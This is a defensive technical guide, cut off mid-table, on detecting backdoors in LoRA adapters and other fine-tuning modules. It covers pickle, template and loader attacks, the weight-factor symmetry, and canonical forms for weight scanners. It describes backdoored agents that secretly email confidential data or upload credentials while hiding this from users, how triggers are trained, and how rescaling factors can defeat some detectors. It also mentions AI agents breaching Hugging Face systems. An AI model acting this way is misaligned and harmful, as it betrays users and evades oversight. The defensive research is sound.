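# Scanning LoRA Adapters and Other Parameter-Efficient Modules for Backdoors

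## What a LoRA adapter is and how it can carry a backdoor

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a large AI model behaves when someone loads the two together. People use adapters to give a general model a house style, a specialist vocabulary or the ability to draw a particular character. They share the files on public sites called hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Whoever downloads an adapter usually knows little about who made it.

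That is a security problem because an adapter can carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Until that condition arises, the adapter works as described. Scanning an adapter means checking it for backdoors before relying on it.

### The base model and the update

An adapter works only with a base model, a large network such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen that its maker has already trained on a broad range of data. The network consists almost entirely of weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices that multiply the data as it passes from layer to layer. Fine-tuning means training the network further on a narrower set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customised version is a complete new copy. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, one copy takes up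 350 GB and a hundred take up 35 TB.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training only a correction to them. Their bet was that the correction could be very simple. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA does not learn a second matrix of that size. It learns two thin ones, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the update to W₀ is

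ΔW = (α/r)BA

The customised model then computes with W₀ + ΔW where the base model used W₀. The rank r is typically small, such as 4 or 16. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune other training settings when the rank changes. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is initially zero and the customised model starts out identical to the base.

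The rank r puts a hard limit on what the update can do, whether useful or malicious. A reduces each input vector to r numbers, and B computes the entire change in the matrix's output from those numbers.

It also makes the file small. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and adapters commonly modify two matrices in each, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each word to the words around it). That makes 64 matrices, each 4096 by 4096. At rank 16, B and A together hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers per matrix, or 8,388,608 for all 64. That is about 0.12% of the model's weights, or about 17 MB at two bytes per number. A full-sized update to just one of these matrices would take 16,777,216 numbers, twice as many as the entire adapter.

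A user can keep the adapter as a separate file or permanently add ΔW to W₀, which is one form of merging. Hu and colleagues note that merging removes any slowdown from the adapter, and that subtracting ΔW restores W₀. Someone who receives only the merged weights can't do this subtraction because they don't have ΔW. A separate adapter file is therefore easier to scan, since it isolates every change to the original weights.

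### Other kinds of adapter

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), which trains a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights, covers four variants of LoRA besides the plain version. QLoRA compresses the base model to 4-bit numbers during training to save memory, and LoRA+ trains B at a much higher learning rate than A. Both produce an ordinary B and A. AdaLoRA writes the update as a product of three matrices, the middle one holding a strength for each direction, and adjusts the rank during training. DoRA separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction, trains the lengths directly and applies a low-rank update to the directions. BA is therefore only part of the change, and computing the true ΔW also requires the base model's weights.

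Outside the low-rank family, bottleneck adapters insert small extra layers into the network, and prefix tuning trains vectors that are placed before the user's input. Neither method produces a ΔW for an existing matrix, so a scanner that scores ΔW cannot check these modules.

### What a backdoor does

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. Sun and colleagues define this with a two-case function in which the model gives its normal output if the input lacks the trigger and the attacker's desired output if the input contains it.

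In *The Mole in the Model*, published by the security company Origin, Kaplan (2026) gives the example of a pharmaceutical researcher who uses a local AI assistant that can send email, search and save notes. Such an assistant is an agent, meaning that software carries out the actions the model's output calls for. Kaplan trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on about 200 synthetic examples. With the adapter, the model answers ordinary questions normally. But when the researcher pastes in confidential compound data and asks for help with a report, the model first issues a command that emails the data to an outside address, then writes a helpful reply that doesn't mention the email. The chat window shows only the reply. In the demonstration, the email tool was a dummy, so nothing left the machine.

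Mike Hepburn of the software company Red Hat rebuilt this attack in September 2026. Training took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card and produced a 35 MB adapter. Hepburn then ran four prompts with and without the adapter. The base model leaked nothing. With the adapter loaded, the assistant still emailed a colleague correctly on request and answered a public question normally, but it sent the data out on both prompts that contained confidential material. These results show that the attack is possible and takes little compute, but four prompts on a half-billion-weight model give little evidence of how reliably it works.

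*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability in a larger experiment, using LoRA to train coding agents that upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Researchers usually judge a backdoor by its attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is how well the model performs its proper task when no trigger is present. On an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, tested with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered requests, the attack success rate was 99.7%, and the backdoor fired on 0.6% of untriggered requests. The agent issued the right command on 89.3% of untriggered requests, compared with 87.5% for an agent trained the same way without the poisoned examples. None of the replies to triggered requests mentioned the upload, whereas the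 untouched base model, given the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

A good score on the advertised task is no evidence that an adapter is safe, because an attacker also wants it to score well so that people will download it.

Triggers vary a great deal, which makes them harder to find by trying likely inputs. Sun and colleagues tested inserted words and sentences, grammatical patterns, and writing styles. Kaplan's trigger is a topic that comes up in a researcher's ordinary work, so there is no fixed string to search for. It helps the defender a little that the trigger a model learns can be broader than the one in the training data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a backdoor on a reference to a single RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards) and found that a reference to any RFC activated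 it. A tester could have activated that backdoor without guessing the exact phrase.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

*Unreal Thinking* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models' written reasoning, describes the usual threat model. The maker of the base model publishes clean weights. The attacker trains an adapter, with full control over its training data and parameters, and advertises it as an upgrade, such as better reasoning in some field. The user downloads both and combines them, with no reliable way to verify where the adapter came from. The attacker cannot alter the base model or the systems that serve it. The hosting site can remove a reported file, but copies may remain in mirrors and forks.

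Sun and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who poisons the training data and then fine-tunes in a standard way. An attacker who controls the whole training procedure can also shape the weights to look ordinary, so a high published detection rate against data poisoning alone is weak evidence that a scanner would catch this stronger attacker's adapter.

The defender has the adapter's weights and a trusted copy of the base model, but may not know the training data, the trigger or even the task. Documentation rarely supplies this information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a derived model's description page was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models had pages containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Longer pages would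 not help much, because the attacker writes the page for a backdoored adapter.

Kaplan thinks the base model deserves no special confidence, because a lab could plant a backdoor in it before release. That may be right, but it is a separate problem, because comparing an adapter with its base can expose only what the adapter adds. Scanning a downloaded adapter also doesn't help if an intruder later loads another one into a running server, a route that Red Hat also describes.

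### How many adapters there are

By January 2024 Hugging Face held more than 10,000 adapters, according to Sun and colleagues. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) put the number at hundreds of thousands in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, which groups adapters by the maker of their base model, lists 94,320 for Qwen models, 38,865 for Google's, 37,779 for Black Forest Labs' image generators and 13,225 for Meta's. The first eight makers listed total 194,319.

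That table is undated but probably somewhat old. It lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives of every kind, including adapters, while a summer 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new repositories added each day.

Many of these files are of no use to a given downloader. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 adapters from hub searches for two families of base model, and only six passed a basic audit. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were for a different base model from the one the audit specified, and another 18% had weights close to zero. None of this is evidence of malice, and some of the mismatch must come from searching by name. But a defender cannot assume that an adapter matches a given base model, and comparing it against the wrong one is worthless.

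### How to measure a scanner

At this volume nobody can study each file by hand, so a scanner has to produce a score automatically, and someone has to choose a threshold above which it flags the adapter. Two errors are then possible. The false positive rate is the share of benign adapters that the scanner wrongly flags. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of backdoored adapters that it lets through. (Papers on attacks sometimes use the first term differently: Pallakonda and colleagues apply it to a backdoor that fires without its trigger.)

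Suppose three benign adapters score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two backdoored ones score 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 flags both backdoored adapters and one of the three benign ones. Raising it to 0.7 flags no benign adapters but misses one of the two backdoored ones. To compare scanners without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random benign one. Here the backdoored adapter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. A user still has to pick a threshold, and a scanner with a high AUROC can perform badly at that threshold.

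### Three kinds of check

A file scan searches the download for code that could run on the user's machine. It is quick and worth doing, but it cannot find a backdoor like the one Kaplan built, which contains no code. The malicious part is spread through the same matrices of numbers as the useful part.

A weight scan judges the adapter from the numbers in its matrices B and A, without running the model. A major advantage is that the defender does not need to know the trigger. But people can't interpret the individual numbers, so the scan relies on statistical differences between benign and backdoored adapters, which may not hold for a new type of attack. Merging makes detection harder still. *LoRATK*, a 2025 paper, showed that an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and combine it with many useful ones without further training.

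A behavioural scan runs the base model with the adapter on test inputs and checks the outputs, ideally against those of the base model alone. It can show harmful behaviour directly, but only if the backdoor fires during the test, and the defender does not know what triggers it. Kaplan, whose employer sells software that monitors agents at work, concludes that the only defence left is to monitor a model's actions in use. Pallakonda and colleagues, however, could detect their poisoned agents before deployment by sampling outputs at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. They needed only the published weights and a way to recognise suspicious commands.

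## Checking the files for malicious code

Some file formats let a file's author run code on the machine that opens it. This code needs no trigger and can do harm before the model produces any output, so the file scan comes first.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

PyTorch, the library behind most of these models, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of writing an object to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object when it loads the file.

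To rebuild a set of weights, a legitimate pickle file names functions that create a dictionary, make matrices of the right shape and fill them in. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the instructions that matter are GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL, which import a function from a Python library, and REDUCE, which calls it on data supplied in the file. The format does not limit the choice to functions that build matrices. A pickle cannot contain the definition of a new function, but an attacker's file can import Python's built-in function `exec`, which runs any text as a program, and pass it a program written as text. The weights can then load as usual, so the user may notice nothing.

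A pickle scanner reads these instructions without running them and compares the imports with a list. Scanners such as Picklescan and ModelScan look for imports known to be dangerous, so they miss any dangerous function not on their list. Fickling, the scanner described in Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), accepts only imports known to be safe, which catches more attacks but also flags harmless files that use an unfamiliar library. *SafePickle* (2026) criticises most existing scanners for checking only imports and for often labelling benign models as malicious. Researchers have also evaded pickle scanners, for example in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026).

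Another defence is to restrict what Python may do while it opens the file. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, through the `weights_only` setting. The setting is worth leaving on, but *SafePickle* points out that all such loaders still have to process the hostile file, so a gap in the restrictions lets the attack through. A scanner that reads the file without loading it avoids that risk.

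### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face responded with a new format, safetensors, which contains no instructions, so the file cannot make the loader import or call anything. The file opens with a header that lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and position, along with optional text notes. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory.

The security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors in a joint project that, according to Hugging Face, also involved Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced the result. It also mentions loading speeds around 100 times faster on a CPU, which gave people a reason to switch even if they weren't worried about security.

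Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, notes that the safetensors loader also rejects a file unless the matrices listed in the header fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program to the end. An attacker can still hide data in the weights. EvilModel, a 2021 project that Düzgün cites, wrote malware into the least significant bits of a model's weights. But malware stored that way does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, and a safetensors file cannot start that program.

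### What to check in an adapter repository

PEFT is Hugging Face's library for training and loading adapters. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists the three files that PEFT saves: the weights, a configuration file and a README. Only the first two are required for loading. An example LoRA adapter in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, made for a 350-million-weight model, consists of just those two files, with 6.3 MB of weights. Many repositories contain other files, each of which should have a clear purpose.

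The weight file is either `adapter_model.safetensors` or `adapter_model.bin`, which is a pickle. PEFT saves in safetensors format by default, so if a repository has only a .bin file, either it is old or someone chose that format deliberately. If both files are present, there is no reason to download the pickle. PEFT saves adapters with non-default names in subfolders, so the check has to include those too.

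A reviewer can read the header of a safetensors file without loading any model. In a plain LoRA adapter, every tensor name in the header ends in something like `layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight`, which identifies the layer, the matrix and the factor (A or B). Each A should have a matching B, and their shapes should give the same rank. Some other entries are legitimate, such as the extra vector that DoRA stores for each matrix, but any others need an explanation.

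**The adapter configuration**, `adapter_config.json`, gives the rank, the scaling constant α and the matrices that the adapter modifies (`target_modules`). It may also name the base model in the `base_model_name_or_path` field. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how the standard loading function reads this name and automatically fetches that model. The adapter's author therefore chooses which base model the user downloads. An attacker could leave the adapter harmless and point the field at a tampered copy of a well-known model. Users can prevent this by loading a trusted copy of the base model first, then attaching the adapter to it. If the field is empty, the user has to find out which base model is the right one.

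Another field, `modules_to_save`, lists layers that the author retrained in full and saved beside the low-rank matrices. It has legitimate uses, such as retraining a language model's output layer when turning the model into a classifier. But the rank limit does not apply to these layers, and a weight scan that reads only A and B will miss them. Their size at least makes them hard to hide. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is 262 MB, compared with about 17 MB for the entire rank-16 adapter in the earlier example.

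**The tokenizer** splits text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. Adapter repositories often include a copy, and a modified copy could change the model's input. Unless the adapter adds new vocabulary, the user can ignore that copy and use the base model's tokenizer.

**The chat template** is a small program that assembles the conversation, including any system instructions, into the text the model receives. It is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. A malicious template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Templates are short and readable, so the best check is to compare the adapter's template line by line with the base model's. A condition that checks for a phrase in the user's message is suspicious, as is any fixed text missing from the base model's template.

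**Custom code** means Python files in the repository, or an `auto_map` entry in `config.json` that directs the loader to such files. An ordinary LoRA adapter needs neither. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run a repository's code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and somebody who just wants to load an adapter should leave it off.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case that shows why scanning only the weight file is not enough. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose `config.json` led to a program for stealing passwords and keys. The same program was in two pickle files, and the chat template contained a separate attempt to run code. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, only the code. Hugging Face gave no warning about this second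 model, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Which scanners Hugging Face runs

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs the open-source antivirus program ClamAV on every file whenever someone uploads a change. A file then receives an "ok" or "infected" badge. If a file has no badge, its scan may not have started, may still be running or may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean that the file is clean.

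The hub also runs its own pickle scan, which displays the imports beside each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. The page with this warning describes only the pickle and ClamAV scans, and its statement that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks is out of date. Cisco, whose security division develops ClamAV, has since added detection of unsafe code in files with the extensions .pt and .pkl, which are common for pickles.

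Three outside companies also contribute results. Protect AI's Guardian, described on Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, looks for attacks in pickle, in the Keras model format and elsewhere. JFrog's scanner aims to reduce false alarms. Hugging Face has observed that code inside model files is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what any code it finds would do. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines, announced that its findings would appear on Hugging Face's file pages.

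Hugging Face's ClamAV malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to Hugging Face documentation cited in KIberblick's German article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A model with 9 billion weights is about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so it would not be scanned unless its owner split it into files under 2 GB. Most adapters are far below the limit.

All of these scanners look for code or for files that resemble known malware. Clean badges are good evidence that a safetensors adapter will not harm the computer when it loads, but they give no information about how the model will behave afterwards.

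### What a scan of the whole hub found

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of these held models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. The scan also examined 572,184 chat templates. It found five malicious models, all in GGUF, with a total of 2,428 downloads.

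Two came from an account called Mir2k and accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. GGUF lacks the strict length rule of safetensors, so a file can hold extra data after the parts listed in its header. Software that runs these models ignores that data, and Mir2k had put a Windows program there that steals passwords and gives an attacker remote control. The chat template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to copy. Running that command extracted and started the program, which loading the model alone did not do.

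A check covers only the exact version of the file that was checked. Mir2k uploaded the models on November 22 and 24 with clean templates and replaced them on November 26. A user who read the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong with it, although the hidden program was already in the file.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover what the script would have installed.

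ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the live files had set off no alerts from antivirus programs or pickle scanners. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found an identical copy of one still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The title of Düzgün's article mentions over 2,400 victims, but that figure counts downloads, which Düzgün acknowledges are not the same as people.

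The count of five in 3.27 million is best read as a minimum, because a scan of this kind finds only the tricks it is designed to detect, and it would have missed any repository that Hugging Face had already taken down. None of the five was an adapter, but the chat template trick would work just as well in an adapter repository that ships its own template, provided the user's software loads that template.

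### Flaws in the loading software

A repository can also be dangerous because of a mistake in the program that loads it. People commonly load LoRA adapters for image generators with Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for these models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Zafran published on July 27, 2026. Each allowed a malicious repository to run its own Python code on a user's machine without the user's consent.

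Each time, the cause was that the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so an attacker could make the check miss code that the loading step would find. One attack needed only a file with a particular name. Another required changing the repository during a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two requests, which is hard to do for one chosen victim but feasible against a popular repository with many downloads. A further variant bypassed the check when the user loaded a copy already on disk, which is worrying because a careful user would download the files and inspect them before loading.

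Hugging Face fixed the known variants in version 0.38.0 on May 1, almost three months before Zafran published the details. Anyone still using an older version is exposed, and the safetensors format doesn't protect them, because the malicious code is in a different file.

### A clean file can still carry a backdoor

An adapter can carry a backdoor even if its weights are in safetensors, its configuration names the right base model, its template matches the original and it comes with no code.

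Lelle, for example, trained an adapter to make a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model recognise prompt injections, which are inputs with instructions inserted to hijack an AI system. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples planted a reliable backdoor without making the adapter worse at its proper job. The attack requires only choosing the training data. Saved as safetensors, such an adapter is a list of names and shapes followed by numbers, exactly like one trained on honest data.

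An adapter file that contains only numbers can still produce behaviour that depends on a trigger. Take a rank-1 update in which A is the row (0, 0, 1) and B is the column (5, 0). For the input (0.4, 0.7, 0), multiplying by A gives 0, so the update adds nothing and the model behaves like its base. For (0.4, 0.7, 1), multiplying by A gives 1, and B turns this into (5, 0), which adds 5 to the first output. The same five numbers could form a useful adapter or a backdoored one. The adapter is useful if the third input number is 1 when the text mentions a contract, and the larger output makes the model use legal vocabulary. It has a backdoor if that number is 1 when the text contains an attacker's phrase, and the larger output makes the model leak data.

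A backdoor in a real adapter's weights is spread over millions of numbers, and a file scan won't find it by checking for more dangerous imports. Converting a pickle to safetensors removes any code, and Düzgün's tool rebuilds GGUF files without the hidden program, but both are designed to preserve the weights, including any backdoor in them. Finding such a backdoor requires a behavioural scan or a weight scan, such as the one in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*.

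### Backdoored adapters in the wild

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly reported finding a backdoor in the weights of an adapter that a real attacker had uploaded to a hub. The known examples come from researchers and security companies. Strange weights in a hub adapter don't prove an attack either. For example, LayerFault's *lora-anomaly-suite* is a tiny LoRA adapter with deliberately abnormal weights, which its makers label as a test file for scanners.

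Malicious LoRA repositories exist, but the documented one relied on code. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository named test-lora-weights whose two .bin files were pickles. Ali watched the files load in a controlled environment and saw them run commands that collected information about the machine, read system files and contacted outside servers. Ali concludes that relying only on scanners that read files is risky. The case only weakly supports that conclusion, because the repository was already flagged "unsafe" when Ali reported it. It does show that a flag is only a warning, since the files were still available to download.

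The timdedid template is the closest thing to a behavioural backdoor in a real attack. It had a trigger, "What is", and a hidden action, but a file scan could catch it because it was written in readable text outside the weights.

An attacker could also replace a good adapter after its author uploads it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, though Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

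The lack of known cases should probably not reassure users much. The scanners that Hugging Face describes do not test for backdoors in weights, and neither did Malspark. A victim would have to notice rare bad behaviour and then trace it to the adapter rather than to the base model or an unlucky prompt. Backdoored adapters may well be rare for now, because attackers still have easier options. They can put a password stealer in a pickle file without training a model, and it works on anyone who opens the file carelessly. But nobody has published a survey of the hub's adapter weights that would show how rare backdoors are.

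## Removing the ambiguity in how an adapter's weights are written

A weight scan has to start from the matrices B and A, because the adapter file contains those. But the model uses only their product, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. Two files can therefore contain completely different numbers and make a model behave identically, so a scanner needs some way to treat them alike.

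### Different files, same update

Take any r × r matrix G that has an inverse, G⁻¹. Replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A. The new matrices have the same shapes as the old ones, and their product is

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA

because GG⁻¹ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. ΔW is therefore the same, and so is the model's output for every input, with or without a trigger, apart from tiny rounding differences.

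At rank 1, G is a single number. Let B be the column (3, 4) and A the row (1, 0). Their product is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). The norm of B (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 5 and the norm of A is 1, so the ratio of norms is 5. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 gives (30, 40) and (0.1, 0). The norms are now 50 and 0.1, so their ratio is 500, but the product is unchanged.

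At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B. Suppose B has columns b₁ and b₂ and A has rows a₁ and a₂, so that BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. Replacing b₂ with b₁ + b₂ and a₁ with a₁ − a₂ gives b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂, which is the same sum. At rank 16, G has 256 entries, and almost any choice of them leaves BA unchanged. Each weight matrix that the adapter modifies has its own G.

Lelle computed the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of B and A as one feature for detecting backdoors. Its average over an adapter's matrices separated backdoored from clean adapters with an AUROC of 0.867, and its spread across matrices reached 0.875. An attacker could set both to any value by rescaling B and A, without retraining or weakening the backdoor. Rescaling cannot change Lelle's best feature, which uses the norms of the products BA and reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the same 34 adapters. Only four of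 those adapters were clean, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the log ratio showed no advantage in accuracy.

Even without an attacker, a classifier that reads raw factors has to learn from examples that very different factors can represent the same adapter. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) rewrote adapters with random matrices G of increasing strength and checked whether a classifier still gave the same predictions. Agreement fell sharply when the classifier read raw factors, but stayed high when they first converted each adapter to a standard form.

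### Multiplying the factors out

The obvious remedy is to compute BA and give the product to the scanner. G cancels, nothing about the update is lost, and adapters of different ranks have the same shape. PEFTGuard, a detector from Sun and colleagues, does this.

The drawback of using the products is their size. For the rank-16 Llama-2-7B adapter in the earlier example, the products hold 128 times as many numbers as the factors, which at four bytes per number is about 4.3 GB compared with 34 MB. This is manageable for one adapter but becomes a serious problem when training a classifier on thousands.

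### Getting singular values from a small matrix

A scanner can often make do with a summary of ΔW, and the most common one is its singular values. Any matrix of rank r or less can be written as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. Each vᵢ is a direction in the input, each uᵢ is a direction in the output, and both have length 1. The v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. The update measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. Writing a matrix this way is called singular value decomposition, or SVD. The σ's are never negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. In the rank-1 example, ΔW is 5 times the column (0.6, 0.8) times the row (1, 0), so its one non-zero singular value is 5.

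Singular values depend only on ΔW, which makes them immune to rewriting. There is also a way to compute them without ever building ΔW. It relies on QR factorisation, a standard procedure that splits a tall matrix into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small triangular matrix R. (This version is called "thin" because Q has only r columns.) Apply it to B and to the transpose of A:

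B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

Both R_B and R_A are r × r. Substituting gives

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ

where M = R_B R_Aᵀ is also r × r. Multiplying a vector by Q_B moves it into a larger space but doesn't change its length, and the same is true of Q_A. All the stretching that the update does must therefore be in M. More formally, (BA)ᵀ(BA) = Q_A MᵀM Q_Aᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as MᵀM, and singular values are the square roots of those eigenvalues. So BA and M have the same non-zero singular values.

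In the rank-1 example, R_B is 5 and R_A is 1, so M is 5. After the rewriting, R_B is 50 and R_A is 0.1, so M is still 5. At higher ranks, a rewriting can rotate M, so a scanner should use the singular values of M rather than its individual entries.

At rank 16, the scanner decomposes a 16 × 16 matrix with 256 entries instead of a 4096 × 4096 matrix with 16.8 million. Han and colleagues give the computation for the QR route as proportional to (d + k)r² + r³, for a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, which comes to about 2.1 million here. The corresponding figure for forming BA, before decomposing it, is dkr, or about 268 million. In their timing test, the median time per decomposition fell from 73 milliseconds to 0.78, with negligible numerical differences.

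Backdoor researchers already use this shortcut. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes most of its 20-number signature from M, and *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to each attention head separately. Lelle's norm of BA can also be computed from M, since it is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Some statistics need the full matrix, such as the kurtosis in the 20-number signature, which measures how heavy-tailed the entries of ΔW are.

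### Keeping the directions as well

Singular values measure how strong an update is in each direction but don't identify those directions, so two adapters with identical singular values can do entirely different things. For example, replacing B with −B reverses every change to the model's weights but leaves every singular value the same.

A scanner can preserve that information by keeping the singular vectors too. If M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ is the SVD of the small matrix, then the columns of Q_B Û and Q_A V̂ are the u's and v's of the full update, so finding them takes little extra computation.

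The vectors u and v are almost unique. The first remaining ambiguity is sign, because flipping the signs of u and v together doesn't change their product. In the rank-1 example, the column (−0.6, −0.8) times the row (−1, 0) gives the same matrix as before. At rank 16, each of the 16 pairs can be flipped independently, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, equivalent ways to write one update. A fixed rule removes this ambiguity, such as making the entry with the largest absolute value in each u positive.

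Ties between singular values are harder to resolve, because the tied directions can be rotated together to give another valid decomposition, and no rule for choosing among the decompositions is obviously right. Exact ties should be rare in trained adapters, but near-ties are also a problem because a small numerical error can change the singular vectors a lot. Directions whose singular value is zero are arbitrary and best ignored. Han and colleagues handle these cases by always running the same deterministic procedure, which makes the result reproducible up to rounding.

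In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) tried another way of standardising the factors, which they call O-Align. It picks one adapter as a template and rotates every other adapter's factors to match it as closely as possible. This takes little compute, since it requires only the SVD of an r × r matrix. But it corrects only for rotations and reflections, so the trick in the rank-1 example, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10, would still work.

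### GL-net

Putterman and colleagues also designed a neural network, GL-net, whose output cannot change when someone rewrites the factors. It is named after GL(r), the "general linear" group of invertible r × r matrices.

Its first layer multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by the transpose of a learned matrix Ψ:

B̃ = ΦB and Ã = AΨᵀ

If the file contains BG and G⁻¹A instead, the layer outputs ΦBG = B̃G and G⁻¹AΨᵀ = G⁻¹Ã, which is the original output rewritten by the same G. A layer with this property is called equivariant. Putterman and colleagues prove that every equivariant linear layer has this form, multiplying B on the left by a matrix Φ and A on the right by a matrix Ψᵀ.

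The last stage, the invariant head, multiplies the two outputs together. This cancels G, since B̃GG⁻¹Ã = B̃Ã, and an ordinary network can then process the result. Because B̃Ã = Φ(BA)Ψᵀ, the head receives a learned compression of the update BA. Φ and Ψ reduce each side to about 32 rows or columns, so the product has about 1,024 entries instead of 16.8 million.

GL-net can stack several equivariant layers with non-linear steps between them. A typical non-linear step would break the symmetry, so GL-net instead rescales each row of B by a factor that depends on the sum of the corresponding row of BA, and does the equivalent for A. In the experiments, a single linear layer was frequently enough, and the non-linear step was often left out.

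### W2T's canonical tokens

W2T (Weight-to-Token) removes the ambiguity before the adapter is passed to the network. It runs the QR and SVD steps described above and turns each triple (uᵢ, vᵢ, σᵢ) into a token, a fixed-length list of numbers. The two directions determine the token's basic content, and the singular value then rescales and shifts it.

The rest is a Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The first stage compares the r tokens from a single weight matrix and averages them, counting those with larger singular values more heavily. The second stage compares the results across all the matrices in the adapter, each labeled with its layer and matrix type. The output is a single list of numbers that represents the whole adapter and can be used to train a simple classifier.

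A practical advantage over GL-net is that any standard architecture works once the input is in canonical form. When Han and colleagues removed the canonical form and fed in B and A directly, performance dropped nearly to the level of networks that don't account for the symmetry. Removing either Transformer stage reduced performance much less.

### What these networks could predict

Both groups trained large collections of adapters and tried to recover facts about each one from its weights. Putterman and colleagues made about 3,900 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on 21 pictures of one celebrity. They made another 2,046 trained on different mixtures of ten image classes, and 2,000 for a small Qwen language model. Han and colleagues built larger collections, with between 10,000 and 20,000 adapters each. The table compares both groups' results with those of networks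 that read raw factors. Where Han and colleagues tried several such networks, the table gives the best of their scores.

| Prediction from the weights | Source | Raw factors | GL-net | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facial attributes (accuracy) | Putterman and colleagues | 72.4% | 91.3% | – |
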